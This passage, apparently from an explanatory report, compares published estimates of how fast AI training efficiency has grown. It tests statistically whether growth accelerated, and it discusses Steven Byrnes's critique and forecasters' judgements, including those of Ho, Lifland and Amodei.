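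|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | images, AlexNet's accuracy | retraining | 1.7 | none | |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | images, accuracy | statistical fit | 2.5 | 1.4 to 10 | 95%, bootstrap |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 preprint | 2012–2023 | language, loss | statistical fit | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 | 95%, bootstrap |
| Ho and colleagues, NeurIPS version | 2012–2023 | language, loss | statistical fit | 3.9 | 2.1 to 12 | 90%, bootstrap |
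| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | language, loss | retraining, then extrapolation | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 | chosen scenarios |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | language, ten benchmarks | retraining | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 | one standard deviation |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | language, METR's time horizon | trend, with the return to compute measured separately | 3.5 | 1.9 to 37 | 95% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | mainly 2023–2025 | language, capability score | trend, with the return to compute measured separately | 6 | 1 to 50 | outer ends of three 95% intervals |
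| Scher | 2023–2025 | language, benchmark index | matching | 16 | 2 to 200 | 80%, personal judgement |
| Amodei | none | language, cost | personal judgement | 4 | none | |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | none | language, all training compute | personal judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 | 80%, personal judgement |

No estimate covers 2020 to 2023 alone. The studies that begin in 2012 average those years with earlier ones, and the two that begin in 2019 average them with later ones. If efficiency growth had jumped in 2021 and stayed high, several of these averages would be slightly higher, but none would show a sudden change.

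Every study whose data end by 2023 measures performance by image accuracy or language-model loss, while every study with data up to 2025 uses benchmarks or task length. The methods also differ, because researchers dropped the augmented scaling law when they moved from loss to benchmark scores. Comparisons down the column of annual factors therefore mix differences in period, performance measure and method.

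The intervals also differ in kind. Patel and Han's would be about 1.42 to 1.74 at the 95% level, still the narrowest in the table, because they controlled the training themselves. Scher's range is for his forecast of 20 for the following year, and his median of 16 has no interval. The 2025 study's lower end of 1 is rounded down from about 1.3, so it does not mean that there may have been no progress. It comes from the LLaMA 2 family, where algorithmic quality rose by at least 0.05 units a year and k was 0.20, which gives a factor of exp(0.05/0.20). Epoch AI lists the study's range as 2 to 50.

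### Testing the difference between 2.7 and 6

Ho and colleagues describe their 2025 estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The intervals overlap, but the rates could still differ.

Two estimates can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. If two independent estimates each have a standard error of 1, their intervals extend 1.96 to either side and overlap until the estimates are 3.92 apart. But the standard error of the difference is √2, or about 1.41, so a gap of about 2.77 is already statistically significant. A smaller gap may also be real but undetected because the data are too noisy.

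The published intervals allow a rough test of the difference itself. Annual factors multiply from year to year, so the test uses their natural logarithms. For a 95% interval,

standard error = ln(upper end / lower end) / 3.92.

On a natural-log scale, with both ranges treated as 95% intervals, the 2024 preprint's range of 1.8 to 6.3 gives a standard error of 0.32, and the 2025 range of 1 to 50 gives 1.00. The estimates differ by ln(6/2.7), or 0.80, with a standard error of √(0.32² + 1.00²), or 1.05. The later rate is higher by about 0.8 standard errors, well below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

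The gap would have to reach 1.96 × 1.05, or 2.06, to be significant. That is a ratio of about eight between the annual factors, so the later estimate would have had to be about 21 instead of 6. Even a true eightfold rise would produce a significant result only about half the time, and the rise would have to be about 19-fold to have an 80% chance of being detected.

The table repeats the test with other versions of each estimate. For 90% intervals, the divisor is 3.29.

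| Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Ratio | Gap in standard errors | Ratio needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7, preprint | 6, main approach | 2.2 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 3.9, NeurIPS, preferred formula | 6, main approach | 1.5 | 0.4 | 9 |
| 3.0, NeurIPS, across formulas | 6, main approach | 2.0 | 0.4 | 28 |
| 2.7, preprint | 2.7, k from all models | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3 |
| 2.7, preprint | 20, regression on compute and date | 7.4 | 3.6 | 3 |

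Using the interval that Ho and colleagues published for all their formulas together, only a 28-fold ratio would have counted as a detectable change. The preferred formula in the same version has a narrower interval, but that interval includes 6, so even a later rate measured at exactly 6 would not differ significantly from 3.9.

The two later estimates, in the last two rows, differ because of the method used. Both come from the appendix to the 2025 paper and use the same capability scores, but one implies no change since the earlier period and the other a highly significant rise. Each interval is fairly narrow because it is calculated as if the method were correct. The wide range around 6 better reflects the disagreement between methods.

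The test treats the two estimates as independent, but both studies have the same lead author and assume that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the gap would be 0.9 standard errors instead of 0.8. The test also assumes that the errors are roughly normal on the log scale, but the preprint's interval extends about twice as far above the estimate as below it. Using only the upper half of that interval and the lower half of the later study's interval again gives a gap of 0.8 standard errors.

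A more serious problem is that the range of 1 to 50 is not a 95% interval, though it is probably not much too wide. The central estimates for the three Llama families are 4, 5 and 20, and the standard deviation of their logarithms alone is 0.87, slightly below the 1.00 used in the test.

A more precise study could settle whether efficiency growth has sped up. If the true rates were 2.7 and 6, and the preprint's interval were right, the interval for the later rate would have to be no wider than about 3.7 to 9.8 for the difference to be significant. Narrowing it that far would require better data on training compute and on how much extra compute improves capability.

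### Holding the task or the method fixed

Changing the method can move an estimate by as much as the supposed acceleration from 2.7 to 6, a factor of 2.2, even when the task stays the same. For image classifiers, the statistical fit gives a factor 1.5 times as large as retraining does. For language models up to 2023, the fits give factors 1.3 to 1.9 times as large as the extrapolated experiments do. The highest central estimate from the 2025 capability scores is more than seven times the lowest.

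Comparing estimates from the same method removes part of this problem, since a constant bias cancels.

| Method | Earlier annual factor | Later annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining small models | 1.7 (images, 2012–2019) | 1.57 (language, 2019–2025) |
| Matching models of equal performance | 1.7 and 2.0 (loss) | 10 and 16 (benchmarks) |
| Regression on resources and date | 2.7 and 3.9 (loss) | 20 (benchmarks) |
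| Time horizon, with a fixed return to compute | 3.5 | 10 to 25 |

The last row extends a calculation by Whitfill and colleagues, who assumed a constant trend from 2019 to 2025 and so could not detect a change of pace. But Ho and colleagues cite METR data in which the doubling time of the horizon may have dropped from seven months to four in 2024. A four-month doubling time means the horizon grows eightfold a year. With γ, the return to compute, at 0.45, effective compute would have to grow about 100-fold a year to produce that rise, instead of 14-fold. If training compute kept growing about fourfold a year, as the estimate of 3.5 implies, efficiency growth would rise from 3.5-fold to about 25-fold a year.

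Epoch AI's smaller estimate of the acceleration on METR's tasks, 40%, would raise the annual factor only to about 10. The result also depends on γ. If γ were 0.6, a four-month doubling time would multiply the annual factor by 4.4 instead of 7.

Three of the four methods show faster growth in the later period. For two of them, matching and regression, the measure also changed between periods, from loss to benchmarks. The time-horizon comparison is more informative because it uses the same measure and method for both periods. Its weakness is that reasoning models use much more compute per answer than earlier models, and the calculation counts the whole benefit of that compute as training efficiency.

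Retraining experiments on small models give the opposite result. This counts against a general speed-up in progress on basic training methods, though such experiments would miss faster efficiency growth in very large models or in post-training.

### Byrnes's objection to figures near 3

Several estimates agree on about 3 times a year, but Steven Byrnes disputes that this establishes a reliable baseline. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that the agreement is a coincidence because each figure describes something different. The three well-known figures he compares are the eight-month halving time from the 2024 study, Amodei's 4 times a year, and the 3 times a year that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues derived from inference prices. As halving times, they are 8, 6 and 7½ months.

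He attributes the first mostly to larger training runs, which widen the transformer's advantage over the LSTM without any new invention. This objection is partly about definitions. Developers who switched to transformers did save that compute, but a forecaster who wants to know how fast people discover better methods should exclude that saving.

Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, the share of chip capacity it can use might fall from 60% to 40%. Engineers who restore it to 60% get 1.5 times as much computation from the same chips, but if compute is measured by operations performed, it already includes that gain. Similarly, a company might credit its algorithms with a gain that came from a new chip that allows less precise and therefore faster arithmetic.

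Byrnes also argues, less convincingly, that the figure is implausible because 4 times a year for seven years would be a 16,000-fold gain. Amodei gives 4 as the rate "today" and says it used to be lower. If the rate had risen steadily from 1.68 times a year in 2020 to 4 in 2025, the average would be 2.6 and the total gain over those five years about 120-fold. Byrnes rejects this reading as too generous, but it fits Amodei's wording better than a constant rate does.

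Byrnes accepts the third figure, which concerns the cost of running models. He thinks developers achieved most of the gain by distilling large models into small ones, so the figure is weak evidence about how much compute a new frontier model needs.

Byrnes's own estimate for the core learning algorithm is much lower. He puts the total gain since 2018 at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer itself and well-chosen settings for training it. He allows up to a factor of 3 for mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5 for five other changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2 for everything they left out. His annual rate is close to Patel and Han's measured rate of 1.24 for model recipes. Byrnes says he has no experience training large language models, and he leaves out better data, longer contexts and reasoning training, some of which he thinks are very important.

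As a check, he uses nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open model. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. The 600-fold fall is equivalent to 2.5 times a year. Byrnes suggests the following split:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5 |
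| Better data | 8 |

Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it by a factor of 40 over seven years, or 1.7 a year, the same as Hernandez and Brown's rate for image classifiers. Byrnes offers the split as a plausible guess and did not measure the parts, so the match may be a coincidence. But the split shows how costs can fall by a factor of 2.5 a year while training efficiency grows no faster than it did in the 2010s.

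### Expert judgement

Researchers who know this evidence well disagree less than you would expect from their headline numbers. In May 2025 the forecaster Eli Lifland collected several of their judgements for a forecast of AI progress. Ho told him that progress in pre-training alone, measured by loss, had probably been somewhat below a factor of 3 per year over the previous two or three years. That is no faster than the average Ho and his colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023, and perhaps a little slower.

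Ho and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, each attributed roughly half of all recent progress to software and half to compute. Training compute has been growing about 4.5-fold a year, so this split implies a similar factor for software. Lifland estimated a factor of about 4 from the evidence, then raised it to 6.3 to allow for methods that save more compute in larger models, though he was very unsure of this adjustment. The efficiency trends he had looked at seemed fairly straight to him, with no clear speed-up.

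Nine months later, writing for Epoch AI, Ho gave a best guess of 10 times a year. He had seen new estimates of 6, 16 and 20 in the meantime, and the change in his guess is not a measurement of faster progress. Ho says only that progress may have sped up. If pre-training still improved by about 2.5 times a year, a total of 10 would require a further factor of 4 from post-training. Estimates of that contribution are rough. Anthropic gives a factor of 3 without explaining it, and Lifland's notes include a figure of about 10, based on a guess at how separate post-training improvements might combine.

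MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4* reports Tamay Besiroglu's view that algorithmic progress had stayed roughly constant. He based this on data about pre-training up to 2023, so total progress could still have been faster since 2024, when reasoning training became important.

Amodei seems to disagree with both Ho and Besiroglu, because he applies his figure of 4 to the cost declines of 2023 and 2024 and says companies were still spending little on reinforcement learning. But his figure is about 3 when hardware is excluded, close to Ho's guess for pre-training in the same years. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the starting point. Amodei measures the speed-up from the 1.68 for image classifiers, while Ho and Besiroglu compare recent language models with earlier ones.
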